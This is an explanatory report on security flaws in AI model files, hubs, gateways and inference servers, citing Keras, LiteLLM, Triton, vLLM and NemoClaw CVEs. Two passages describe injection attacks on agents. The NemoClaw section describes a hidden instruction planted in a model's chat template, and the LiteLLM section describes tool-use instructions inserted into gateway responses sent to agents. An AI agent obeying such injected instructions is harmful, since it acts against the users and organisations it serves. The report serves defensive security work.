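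| Keras, safe mode on | Weights and a JSON description of the model | Depends on which Python functions Keras lets the description name |
| ONNX | Weights and a graph built from a fixed list of operations | Low, but some models don't fit the format |

Files that contain only weights move part of the risk to the model's code. If a user downloads safe weights but also copies the code from the same untrusted publisher, the publisher can put the attack in the code.

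The researchers also looked at five hubs, the websites and services people download models from. Only Hugging Face's hub documented any security scanning. Kaggle Models, TensorFlow Hub and Keras Hub documented none, and PyTorch Hub fetched Python code from GitHub repositories and ran it.

### What Keras's safe mode missed

Keras, a library for building neural networks, lets a model's author write a *Lambda layer*, which is made of the author's own Python code. Safe mode, which is on by default, stops Keras from loading such code from untrusted files. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways to bypass it.

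The first vulnerability, CVE-2025-1550, was in the JSON description. Each entry named the Python module and class for a layer, and Keras did little to check them. A description could therefore name an ordinary Python function that starts other programs, and Keras would call it while building the model. Keras 3.9 fixed this by accepting only names from a short list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.

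The second attack used functions on that list. A model's description could call an internal Keras function that turns safe mode off, and the file could then load a second model with no protection. The researchers' report led to CVE-2025-9906, and part of the attack overlapped with CVE-2025-8747, which JFrog had reported independently. Keras's developers responded by tightening the checks on which objects a description could use and blocking several internal functions.

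The third problem, CVE-2025-9905, was easy to exploit because Keras silently ignored the safe-mode setting for models in its older HDF5 format. Google's security team, which handles reports for Keras, declined to treat this as something to fix, saying that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary and that "models are code". Keras's developers disagreed and extended safe mode to the old format in version 3.11.3, which fixes all three problems.

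In the first two attacks, the JSON held only names and values, and the danger came from Keras turning the names into function calls. A program that does this loses much of the safety that JSON provides, so Google's statement that "models are code" seems right for any format that can describe a model this freely. ONNX avoids most of the danger by having a fixed list of operations, but it can't represent every model.

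The researchers found three more flaws in Skops, a library for sharing models made with scikit-learn. Skops lists the unfamiliar items in a file and asks users to approve each one. In two of the flaws, the name the user approved didn't match the function Skops ran. Version 0.12.0 fixed both. In the third, a feature for writing a model's documentation loaded any file that wasn't a real Skops archive as an unrestricted pickle, whatever the file's name. Version 0.13.0 requires users to explicitly allow this.

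### Scanners and what users believed

Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and displays a combined label. With the company's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their six demonstration attacks and some ordinary models for comparison several weeks after the CVEs became public. They had not tried to disguise the attacks.

| Uploaded file | Hugging Face's label |
|---|---|
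| Keras attack through the JSON description | Unsafe |
| Keras attack through internal functions | None, because one scan never finished |
| Keras attack in the old format | Unsafe |
| Two Skops attacks that got past the user's review | Safe |
| Pickle file posing as a Skops file | Unsafe |
| Harmless Keras models with a Lambda layer | Unsafe |
| Harmless Keras models without one | Safe |

None of the scanners supported the Skops format, which Hugging Face had introduced. One returned "No issue" and another "not a model", and the hub combined these into "Safe". An "unsupported format" label would have been accurate. A third scanner identified pickle files partly by their names, so it flagged a malicious file when the name ended in .pkl but labeled the same file "not a pickle" when the name ended in .json.

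By April 2025, Protect AI, one of Hugging Face's scanning partners, had recorded 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. That total can't be a count of attacks, because Protect AI's scanner marked harmless Lambda layers as suspicious in the test. Separate monitoring of Hugging Face over three months found 91 malicious models.

The researchers also surveyed machine-learning practitioners without telling them that the study was about security. Fifty-three who had loaded or shared models rated, from 1 to 10, how comfortable they would be running short programs that loaded someone else's model.

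| | Average comfort | Worried about hidden code |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, *weights_only* off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, *weights_only* on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

Nine of the 53 respondents worked mainly in cybersecurity. Four of those nine still worried about Keras in safe mode, compared with only four of the other 44. Thirty-nine of the 53 said that hubs with scanners would make them more comfortable.

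Safe mode blocks the simplest attacks, so some increase in comfort is reasonable, but the average of 7.8 still looks too high for a setting that Google's security team would not rely on. The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and personal contacts, so the exact figures may not hold for practitioners in general. PyTorch's restricted reader limits a file far more strictly than Keras's safe mode does, but it reassured people less, perhaps because they also had to get the model's code separately, or because *weights_only* sounds less comforting than "safe".

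### Models that come with Python files

Some models openly include code. The Transformers library, which many engines and applications use to load models from Hugging Face, has a setting for this named *trust_remote_code*. If a user turns it on, the library downloads Python files from the model's repository and runs them with the same access as the user's own programs.

In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how common such code is on five hubs. They put the total at around 45,000 repositories, though their per-hub figures add up to 46,097. They then searched the code for risky patterns using automatic tools, including Bandit and Semgrep.

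| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Of these, flagged by Bandit | Flagged by Semgrep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.7%) | 7.7% | 4.6% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.2%) | 31.9% | 4.5% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.6%) | 6.7% | 15.9% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.2% | 38.5% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.0% | 12.5% |

The share of Hugging Face repositories with custom code is small, but it gives a forgotten experiment the same weight as a model that thousands of companies run. The study's example of a model with custom code is DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models of 2025. New repositories with custom code rose from a few dozen a month in late 2022 to a peak of 4,898 in April 2025.

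To exclude old scripts that nobody runs, Siddiq and colleagues traced which Python files could run while a model was loading, which left 67,009 of 128,487. On four of the five hubs, more than three quarters of Bandit's findings in these files concerned the handling of errors and unexpected conditions. Most of these were *assert* statements, which stop a program if a condition is false and rarely help an attacker. Semgrep's most common finding, by contrast, was unsafe deserialization, which made up roughly half to three quarters of its findings on most hubs. So a user who allows a model's Python code to run may also be allowing that code to unpickle other files.

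Bandit also found thousands of places where a model's code downloaded more files from Hugging Face without checking that they were the expected ones. An operator who reads every line in a repository could still run code downloaded later from another.

These tools look for careless programming rather than malice. A hostile author can write tidy code that sends the operator's keys to another server without exploiting any weakness, because the operator has already agreed to run the code. The researchers also tried PickleScan and other scanners designed for model files, which found nothing in the code that runs during loading. That is weak evidence of safety, since these scanners mainly inspect saved model objects, not ordinary Python files.

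Siddiq and colleagues describe several ways an attacker can deliver hostile code in a model. The attacker can publish an altered copy of a popular model, take over a trusted author's account and change the original, or tamper with a stored copy between the hub and the user. Choosing a model from an author with a good reputation helps only against the first of these attacks.

### A setting that covered only one way in

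Leaving *trust_remote_code* off should prevent this, but for about six months it did not in some versions of Transformers. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Hugging Face Transformers library allowed arbitrary code execution* describes CVE-2026-4372, which let an attacker run code by putting a malicious entry in a model's configuration file. The code ran when a user loaded the model in the normal way, even with the setting off, and the user saw no sign of trouble.

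The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, and only if the user had also installed *kernels*, a package Transformers uses to fetch fast GPU routines from Hugging Face. The setting controlled whether Transformers ran Python files from the model's own repository, but the library always read the configuration file. The *kernels* requirement suggests that an entry in that file could make the library load code by another path, which the setting did not cover. Keras's safe mode failed on old files for a similar reason, because the code that loaded them never received the safe-mode setting.

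The llama-cpp-python flaw let attackers run code through the chat template. A loader may also read a configuration file, a tokenizer and the weights, so a single on-off setting protects the user only if the loader applies it to all of them.

The affected versions of Transformers had an estimated 232 million downloads. That figure overstates the number of vulnerable computers, because automated systems download the same library repeatedly and many users would not have had the *kernels* package. Hugging Face fixed the flaw in version 5.3.0 and advised people to treat loading a model as running code. SC Media names systems that automatically evaluate new models as especially exposed. They routinely load strangers' files, often with nobody watching, on machines that hold cloud credentials and API keys an attacker would want to steal.

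## Where do permission checks fail?

Before acting on a request, a service must perform *authentication*, which establishes who is calling, usually from a key or password. It must also perform *authorization*, which establishes whether that caller may use this function (say, deleting a model) on this object (say, a particular customer's file).

Permission checks in inference services fail in four main ways. Some services don't check callers at all. Some identify the caller but don't check who owns the object. Others restrict most administrative functions but leave one unrestricted. And some fetch addresses for callers who could not reach them directly.

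### Servers that check nobody

vLLM, Triton and Intel's model server all leave authentication off by default. Ollama's programming interface has none at all, so The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) recommends putting a gateway or an authenticating proxy in front of every copy.

These defaults are defensible as long as only trusted programs can connect to the engine. A password between two programs on the same laptop protects very little, and an engine in a data centre often sits behind a gateway that has already checked the caller's key. But a single changed network setting can let others connect.

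Monitoring tools have the same problem. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter publishes each GPU's temperature, memory use and errors for other programs to collect. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 servers exposing it to the internet without authentication. About a quarter also exposed debugging functions, some of which let callers choose how long a request stays open. Enough such requests at once could use up the exporter's memory and crash it, and might slow down any model running on the same machine.

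Lava's researchers reproduced the exposure of the debugging functions in an unmodified copy of NVIDIA's official container. They had first assumed that careless operators were responsible. NVIDIA gave the flaw, CVE-2026-47483, a score of 8.2 and published a security bulletin on July 28, 2026.

### How a website could reach a local model

According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model*, NVIDIA released NemoClaw in March 2026 as a safer way to run AI agents, programs in which a model acts on a user's behalf. NemoClaw keeps the agent in a sandbox and can run its model on the user's own computer through Ollama.

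Ollama normally listens only on 127.0.0.1, the *loopback* address, which a computer uses to connect to itself. The sandbox runs in a container with its own network, so the agent inside it could not reach Ollama at that address. NemoClaw therefore made Ollama listen on all the computer's network connections. *Drive-By Agent Hijacking* (Itach and Luz, 2026) explains that any device on the same network could then use Ollama without a password, and so could a website the user visited.

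Browsers normally prevent a page on one website from reading data from another. They tell websites apart mainly by name, such as example.com, rather than by the numerical address of the server. The domain name system (DNS) translates names into addresses, and the owner of a name chooses which address it translates to.

In *DNS rebinding*, an attacker changes the IP address that a website's name leads to while someone has the page open. The name first leads to the attacker's server, which supplies a page containing a script. The attacker then points the same name at 127.0.0.1. When the script requests more data, the browser still treats the destination as the same website, but the request goes to a program on the visitor's own computer.

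Ollama normally defends against this by checking the hostname that the browser includes in each web request and rejecting any that isn't local. But it skips this check when it listens on anything other than the loopback address, presumably because a server on a network can have many legitimate names. A second check compares the hostname with that of the website making the request. After rebinding, both are the attacker's domain, so the request passes.

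Exploit Intel's *CVE-2024-28224* (2024) describes an earlier DNS rebinding flaw that Ollama fixed in version 0.1.29. NemoClaw's network setting turned off the protection that would have stopped the new rebinding attack.

An attacker who got in could run, copy, replace or delete models. Itach and Luz also added a hidden instruction to a model's chat template. They chose the template over the model's stored system prompt because the agent sends its own system prompt, which overrides the stored one. The template processes every message, so the instruction reached the model in every later conversation, and the agent could not see it. The sandbox still limited what the agent could do to the computer, but not what a misled agent could do with the source code, cloud services and company accounts it had permission to use.

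Reports conflict on the fix for this flaw, CVE-2026-65105. Network Security Magazine's *A Malicious Webpage Could Poison Your Local AI Model Behind NVIDIA NemoClaw* (2026) lists version 0.0.35 as the fix for macOS and Linux, with Windows users still at risk on August 25, 2026. Two days later, eSecurity Planet's *NVIDIA Patches High-Severity NemoClaw Flaw After Model-Poisoning Demo* (2026) reported that NVIDIA had patched the flaw. Windows users would do well to check that Ollama listens only on the loopback address, although that restriction may stop the sandboxed agent from reaching its model.

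Ollama's design is partly to blame, because it drops a defence when the program becomes more exposed, which makes it easy to misuse. NemoClaw could have avoided the problem by putting a small proxy in front of Ollama and giving the agent a random key during installation, which a website or a neighbour's computer would not have had.

### Checking the caller but not the object

Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, lets people edit an earlier prompt and generate a new answer. Meta's servers gave each prompt and its answer a number. Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security company AppSecure, found that changing the number in a request returned someone else's prompt and answer, as TechCrunch reported in July 2025. The servers did not check that the prompt belonged to the user who requested it. The numbers were easy to guess, so an attacker could have collected many people's prompts automatically. Meta fixed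 the flaw in January 2025, paid Hodkasia $10,000 and found no evidence that anyone had abused it.

Triton gave a private region of memory a long random name, which would have made this harder to exploit, but an attacker could get Triton to reveal the name. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how the discoverers combined three flaws.

Triton has a separate component, called a backend, for each kind of model. The Python backend is one of the most popular, and several other backends use it internally. Its C++ part handles requests, and a separate process runs the model's Python code. The two exchange data through *shared memory*, a region that more than one process can read and write. Each region has a name, and a process needs the name to open it.

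An attack on Triton began with a very large request that used up the Python backend's shared memory. Triton then returned an error message containing the full name of that memory region. vLLM's CVE-2026-22778 also exposed too much detail in an error message, and attackers could reach it before authentication.

Triton also has a documented feature that lets callers pass data through shared memory, because sending large tensors over a network is slow. A caller can put its input in a region of shared memory and give Triton the region's name. Triton then reads the input from that region and can write the model's output to another. But Triton did not check whether the named region belonged to the caller, so it accepted the name of the Python backend's private region.

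An attacker could then make ordinary inference requests that used the private region for input or output, causing Triton to read and write its own internal memory. The region held pointers and the queue of messages between the backend's two processes. Wiz describes corrupting either as a route to running code on the server, but withholds the details. Someone who took over the server could steal its models, read users' data or change the models' answers.

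Wiz reported the flaws to NVIDIA on May 15, 2025. NVIDIA acknowledged the report the next day and released fixes on August 4. The flaws are tracked as CVE-2025-23319, CVE-2025-23320 and CVE-2025-23334. To get the fixes, operators need version 25.07 or later of both Triton and the Python backend.

The attacker needed no key. Requiring one would have kept strangers out, but a tenant with a valid key could still have used the same method. Removing the memory region's name from the error message would have helped only until the name leaked some other way. The important fix is to make the shared-memory feature refuse regions that don't belong to the caller.

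### One function without a role check

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway. An organisation stores its keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and other providers in it, then gives its staff and programs separate LiteLLM keys. Each user also has a role. Administrators can change how the gateway works, while ordinary users should have much less access.

Like most web software, LiteLLM has a separate address, or *route*, for each function. In CVE-2026-35029, the route for changing the gateway's configuration required a valid key but did not check that the caller was an administrator. *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* (Müller) demonstrates that an ordinary user could obtain secrets, such as the address of the gateway's database, and read files on the gateway's machine. LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer add in *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) that an attacker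 could take over an administrator's account or run code. Version 1.83.0 fixed the flaw by requiring the administrator role.

This kind of mistake is easy to miss in testing. A programmer who tests the function only as an administrator will see it work and won't discover that ordinary users can use it too. A safer design refuses every request to a route until its programmer specifies who may use it. If the programmer forgets, the feature doesn't work, and someone is likely to report the problem.

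LiteLLM had the same problem in two routes that let users test a connection to an external tool before saving it. One type of connection started a program on the gateway's machine, using a command supplied by the caller. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) explains that the routes checked for a valid key but not for a role, so any user with a key could run commands on the server. Version 1.83.7 restricts the routes to administrators.

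Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes three more flaws that an ordinary user could combine to become an administrator and run code. LiteLLM fixed these in version 1.83.14-stable.

### When the key check itself is faulty

Some attackers did not even need a valid LiteLLM key. Dholakia and Jaffer describe a flaw in an optional feature that accepts login tokens from an outside identity provider. To save time, LiteLLM remembered which user each token belonged to, but it looked up the answer using only the token's first 20 characters. Each character holds six bits, so 20 of them hold

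20 × 6 / 8 = 15 bytes

LiteLLM looked up stored user entries by the first 20 characters of a token, which are about enough to name the method used to sign it. Tokens for different people could therefore start with the same 20 characters, and an attacker could forge one that matched another user's entry. LiteLLM now uses a hash (a short fingerprint) of the whole token.

Averlon's *CVE-2026-42208* describes a flaw in how LiteLLM checked ordinary keys. It inserted the text of the caller's key directly into a database query, so an attacker could send text that changed the query in place of a key. In Averlon's *CVE-2026-59822*, LiteLLM did detect that a key was invalid, but one path through the code then replaced the failed result with an empty identity and let the request continue. Here are the faults in LiteLLM's role and key checks side by side:

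| Flaw | What went wrong | What an attacker needed | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | No role check on the configuration route | Any valid key | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | No role check on two test routes | Any valid key | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-35030 | Lookup used only part of a login token | A forged token, with the optional feature on | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42208 | Caller's text became part of a database query | Network access | 1.83.7 |
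| CVE-2026-59822 | A failed check became an empty identity | Network access | 1.84.0 |

A flaw in another project's code can also remove the need for a key. LiteLLM uses Starlette, a Python library for handling web requests. Help Net Security reports that researchers at Horizon3.ai combined CVE-2026-42271 with an authentication bypass in Starlette (CVE-2026-48710) to run commands without a key. Starlette 1.0.1 fixed the bypass. LiteLLM's severity score for a flaw that "needs a valid key" is therefore reliable only if the rest of the software that checks the key is secure.

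### Why a gateway is a valuable target

Someone who breaks into an engine usually gets one machine, with its models and the requests passing through it, but a gateway may hold keys for every AI provider that an organisation uses. According to TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway*, the security company Check Point, which analysed LiteLLM, points out that these keys give direct access to paid services with no further authentication. A thief can use them from anywhere, and the organisation is billed for that use.

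Stolen keys remain usable after a gateway update, so Check Point advises operators to replace the stored keys if they find any sign that someone broke in before the update.

The gateway also handles the model's answers. Obsidian Security demonstrated that an attacker who controlled LiteLLM could insert instructions to use a tool into the responses sent to agents such as Claude Code. The agent would receive these instructions through a connection it already trusted, although the model hadn't written them. A missing role check on the gateway could therefore let an attacker control programs on employees' computers.

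A permission check offers little protection if the server accepts a default key that anyone can look up. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that nearly one in ten LiteLLM servers open to the public still accepted the default key.

### Fetching an address for a stranger

Server-side request forgery lets an outsider use a server to reach addresses they can't reach directly. A server inside an organisation's network can often connect to databases and administrative pages that are closed to outsiders. On a rented cloud machine, it may also be able to reach a *metadata service*, an internal address from which programs on that machine can get cloud credentials. Even if the server doesn't return the response, the error message or the delay may reveal whether something exists at the address.

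TorchServe had an early case, CVE-2023-43654. Operators could add a model by giving TorchServe the web address of an archive. By default, TorchServe accepted any address and required no login to add a model, so an attacker who could reach this function could make the server download an archive from the attacker's own website. Such archives can contain Python code, so this could lead to remote code execution. The flaw affected versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1. Version 0.8.2 added a warning for operators who had not restricted the permitted addresses, but they still had to set the restriction themselves. PyTorch's developers have since stopped actively maintaining TorchServe.

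In CVE-2026-33626, the attacker used an ordinary inference request to LMDeploy, which can run models that accept images. LMDeploy's image loader fetched any address the caller supplied, including internal ones. Version 0.12.3 fixed this.

vLLM lets operators limit downloads to certain domains, but callers could get around the limit because of a disagreement about backslashes. A web address normally has a forward slash between the host's name and the rest. Some programs also treat a backslash as a separator, while others treat it as an ordinary character, so two programs can find different hosts in the same address. vLLM used one library to check the host and another to make the connection. A caller could write an address in which the first library found a permitted host and the second found a forbidden one. Vulners' *vLLM code issues and vulnerabilities* lists versions before 0.14.1 as affected.

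This resembles the case where a filter and a model receive different pictures from the same file. The fix is also similar, since the server can determine the host once and use that result for both the check and the connection. The flaw affected only operators who had restricted domains, because the others had no restriction to bypass.

DNS rebinding can also work against servers, even when they check the host's name correctly. An attacker's domain can resolve to a harmless public address during the check and to an internal address a moment later, when the server connects. To prevent this, the server has to look up the IP address once, check it, and connect to that same address. It also has to check any address the website redirects it to.

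When LiteLLM forwards a request to a provider, it includes the organisation's key. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains that CVE-2026-59823 let any gateway user change the destination to their own server, and LiteLLM would send the key there. Blocking internal addresses would not have prevented this, because the attacker's server could be on the public internet. TechRadar gives the flaw a severity score of only 5.3, which seems low for one that could give a junior employee, or a thief with that employee's key, access to the organisation's accounts with its AI providers.

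LiteLLM has had this problem several times. In version 1.38.10, the caller could choose the address to which LiteLLM sent a chat request, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1547* (2026). Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* reports that this flaw was disclosed in September 2024 and fixed in version 1.44.8. Version 1.83.9 fixed a later flaw, CVE-2026-59823, on April 17, 2026, according to Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA*.

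OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (September 2026) describes another failure, in which checks covered some of the settings a caller could use to change the destination but missed others, including settings placed inside other fields. Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 fixed it, but versions from 1.89.0 to the last release before 1.96.2 were still vulnerable, despite having higher numbers than 1.88.6.

A list of forbidden settings has to cover every way of writing each setting. It would be simpler to tie each stored key to its provider's address and send no stored key when the caller chooses a different address. A user who needs another address can supply their own key for it.

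### How much of this is special to AI?

Check Point's researchers regard the two LiteLLM flaws they analysed as well-understood types of error, ITPro reports. Christopher Jess of the security company Black Duck told Infosecurity Magazine that the flaws were "familiar application security failures". Most of the evidence supports this view. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, ranked failures to check access to individual objects first in its 2023 list of risks for programming interfaces. A tester who knew nothing about machine learning could have found the Meta AI flaw by changing a number, or the LiteLLM configuration flaw by logging in as an ordinary user.

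Still, some common design choices in AI software make these mistakes more likely or more harmful. One is to serve management and inference functions through the same port. Ollama does this, so an operator who opens the port to let people chat with a model also lets them replace it. Ordinary websites have administrative pages too, but adding a model is usually more dangerous than adding a web page, because a model may include its own code. A proxy that forwards only the inference routes reduces this risk.

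Some inference servers also fetch media from web addresses that callers supply. OpenAI's widely copied request format lets callers send either a picture or a link to one. Links are convenient, especially for video, and supporting them helps an engine work with existing applications. But it also lets every caller choose where the server connects. Operators who don't need links can refuse them and accept only uploaded data.

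People also put research code into production. Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, which still handled messages unsafely in November 2025, began as a research system. The Hacker News quotes Lumelsky as saying that inference projects move very quickly and often borrow parts of one another's designs. A few researchers running code on a private cluster may not have needed it to distinguish between users, and its new operators may not realize this.

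That explains little here. Triton is an established NVIDIA product, LiteLLM's developers built it to manage access for organisations, and Meta AI is a consumer service from one of the world's largest technology companies. Fast growth probably better explains LiteLLM's failures, since each of its many functions needs the right check. The NemoClaw flaw came from connecting two programs whose developers had made different assumptions about the network.

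The damage these mistakes cause is often less familiar to security testers than the mistakes themselves. A tester would recognize DNS rebinding at once, but might not realize that an attacker would want to change a chat template. Someone checking LiteLLM might look for stolen passwords and overlook altered instructions to an agent. Check Point recommends including gateways in ordinary security tests and confirming that limited roles actually restrict users. Testers should also try to change a model's template or send a provider's key to the wrong address.

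## How can one user's request expose, alter or delay another's?

A service can check every caller's permissions correctly and still give one customer another's data. Running each request on separate hardware would prevent this but would cost far too much, so services share nearly everything among requests.

| What requests share | Why services share it |
|---|---|
| Connections to databases | Opening a new connection for every request is slow |
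| The KV cache | Many prompts begin with the same text |
| The batch | A GPU is mostly idle if it handles one request at a time |
| One base model with several adapters | Many customers can use a single copy of the weights |
| GPU memory | The engine reuses space as soon as a request finishes |
| The host machine | Few customers need a whole machine all day |

An attacker can exploit some of this sharing with an ordinary account. Other attacks require supplying the model or running a program on the same machine.

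### A reply left on a connection

On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other users' conversations in their chat history. OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* traces the leak to redis-py, an open-source library that connects Python programs to a fast data store called Redis. OpenAI kept copies of user information in Redis so its servers didn't have to query the main database for every request.

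The library kept a pool of open connections and assigned them to users' requests. Each connection had one queue for outgoing queries and another for incoming replies, and the library matched replies to queries by their order. Suppose the server sent Redis a query for Ana's account details, then cancelled her request before reading the reply. The connection went back into the pool with Ana's details still unread. If Ben's request used that connection next, it could receive Ana's details.

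The leftover data was usually of the wrong type, so Ben would get an error message. But if Ben had asked for the same type of data, the reply looked valid. At 1 a.m. Pacific time that day, OpenAI made a change to its server that accidentally caused many more cancellations, which created many more chances for a mix-up.

The bug may also have shown the first message of a new conversation in someone else's history. During a nine-hour window, it may have exposed the payment information of 1.2% of active ChatGPT Plus subscribers. This included names, email addresses, payment addresses, card types, expiry dates and the last four digits of card numbers, but not full card numbers. OpenAI believes that very few people's details reached a stranger, because the stranger had to open a misdirected confirmation email or visit a particular account page during the window.

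No attacker was involved. Someone who knew about the bug could perhaps have caused more cancellations, but would have had little control over whose data came back. OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch and made its own servers check that data from Redis belongs to the user who requested it. That check is useful even with the library fixed, because it would also catch mix-ups with other causes.

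### Testing many requests at once

A test that sends one request at a time would probably never find a bug that lets one user's request affect another's. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents GRIEF, a fuzzer that tests how requests interfere with one another. GRIEF varies a *trace*, a timed list of events from several clients, whereas most fuzzers vary the contents of a single input. In each event, a client can send a request, cancel it, drop the connection or wait.

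GRIEF varies traces by shifting the timing of events, adding or removing events, and joining parts of different traces. For example, it can take a trace that fills the KV cache and follow it with one that puts the engine under heavy load, which forces the engine to discard and reuse cache space. GRIEF measures the engine's delays, memory use and cache activity to choose which traces to vary further.

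It is hard to tell a bug from normal variation. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* points out that language-model services can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, a setting that makes the model always choose the most likely next token. Rounding is one possible cause. If a computer that keeps only three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds down each time and gets 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. An engine may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and the tiny difference can decide between two almost equally likely tokens, after which the rest of the answer may differ too.

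GRIEF therefore reruns a suspicious trace with the same prompts and finds the first token that changed. If the original token was *a* and the rerun produced *b*, it calculates

Δ = log *P*(*b*) − log *P*(*a*)

using the model's probabilities in the rerun. If *b* had a probability of 40% and *a* had 39%, Δ is about 0.03, and rounding could easily explain the change. If *b* had 95% and *a* had 0.1%, Δ is about 6.9, and something else probably went wrong. GRIEF dismisses the case if *a* is still among the most likely tokens and Δ is below a small threshold.

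Some engines also report what happens to each block of their KV cache, so GRIEF can look for suspicious reuse, such as a block that passes from one adapter's request to another's. GRIEF reports such reuse only if it recurs in at least two thirds of reruns.

Zhao and colleagues ran GRIEF for eight hours each on vLLM and SGLang, using a very small language model so that each test was quick. They report 15 potential vulnerabilities, 10 of them confirmed by the engines' developers and two with CVE numbers. Their breakdown by type covers only 13:

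| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Total | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted data or failed isolation | 5 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Severe slowdown | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Crash or hang | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

All 10 confirmed cases are in this table, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain the other two. The attacker in these tests is an ordinary client who sends only valid requests and controls their contents and timing, but can't choose a particular victim or see inside the server.

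### Wrong answers with a disputed cause

The most worrying case was a vLLM bug that seemed to corrupt other users' answers through the KV cache. To measure its effects, Zhao and colleagues gave a larger model school mathematics problems with known answers. They ran each problem alone, alongside an ordinary request, and alongside a request designed to trigger the bug, with ten trials of each.

The answers stayed the same when the other request was ordinary. With the trigger, some were wrong but still fluent. In one problem, a mother receives 24 baby outfits from a friend, 48 at a party and 15 from a relative. The model normally answered 87, but with the trigger it left out the friend's 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. In another, it answered 3,200 before doing any reasoning, then worked out the correct answer, 1,240.

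One of the published examples is weaker evidence. The model correctly calculated that some chickens needed 20 more cups of feed, then kept rechecking its work until it reached its length limit. The grading program took the last number in the response, 40, as the answer. The trigger did disrupt the response, but the model never gave 40 as its answer.

A follow-up test by Zhao and colleagues casts doubt on their description of one symptom as a wrong value copied from another user's request. They replaced the trigger's text with a repeated made-up phrase, and then with a long series of digits, and the victim's wrong answer stayed identical, bit for bit. If the attacker's text had leaked into the answer, changing that text should have changed the answer. They conclude that the trigger disturbs the engine's stored data, while the victim's own prompt and its place in the schedule determine the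 wrong answer. An attacker could therefore spoil another user's answer without being able to choose what it said.

CVE-2026-7141, the CVE for this bug, came from *vllm-project vLLM 0.19.0 Use of Uninitialized Resource* (Zyz3366, 2026). That report makes the stronger claim that vLLM reused KV cache blocks without clearing them, so that one user's conversation could appear word for word in another's answer. None of the examples that Zhao and colleagues published shows this.

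The flaw's existence is now disputed, and GCVE (2026) has marked the record accordingly since at least August 25, 2026. OSV's *CVE-2026-7141* (2026) notes that a proposed patch did not fix the problem, and quotes a third party who thinks ordinary rounding differences between batches could explain it. The record lists versions up to 0.19.0 as affected and gives no fixed version. The severity score is 6.3, or 2.9 if the calculation accounts for the fact that only demonstration code exists.

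Both explanations have some support. Running an ordinary request alongside the problem did not change the answer, and producing 3,200 before any reasoning seems a large effect for a rounding error. But rounding depends on the shape of the batch and not on what other users wrote, which would explain why the trigger's wording made no difference. The ordinary request may have produced batches of a different shape.

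vLLM has an optional setting that makes results independent of the batch. Repeating the experiment with it turned on would help to settle the matter, because rounding differences should disappear and the effects of leftover data should not. At present there is fair evidence that one client could change another's answers, and little that it could read another's conversation.

The dispute also affects GRIEF's total of 10 confirmed bugs. Zhao and colleagues count findings with CVE numbers as confirmed, but the disputed finding's CVE number came from VulDB, a vulnerability database, not from vLLM's maintainers.

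### One client that stalled the others

GRIEF also found that one client could make vLLM almost unusable for others. Zhao and colleagues had eight clients send short requests to a server, and 3,618 finished normally, with a median wait of 12.1 milliseconds for the first token. Then another client began sending one kind of valid request, never more than one at a time. Over the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests received a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. When the interfering client stopped, wait times returned to normal.

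The paper reports a 1,361-fold increase in the wait for a first token, although its medians imply an increase of about 1,550-fold (18.8 ÷ 0.0121). Both figures understate the problem because they exclude requests that never got a token.

The interfering request added so much work to each step of vLLM's engine core that the operating system repeatedly paused the engine core, leaving the GPU idle during each pause. Other requests were delayed by these pauses rather than by ordinary queueing behind a slow job. A fairer queue would not have helped, because the part of the program that manages the queue was also paused.

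The server reported no errors, unlike one that crashes when a request exhausts its memory. An operator who checked only whether the process was running would have thought the server was healthy. Zhao and colleagues withheld the request's exact settings and did not name a version that fixes the fault.

In SGLang, requests for different adapters could crash the whole server. GRIEF found this fault in about two minutes, using a 53-event trace in which every request was valid. The trace combined a nearly full KV cache, prompts of very different lengths, requests for the base model and two adapters, and a burst of requests for one of those adapters. SGLang could handle each condition separately, but the combination caused its scheduler's list of active adapters to differ from the set that was loaded. A later check detected an invalid batch and stopped the process.

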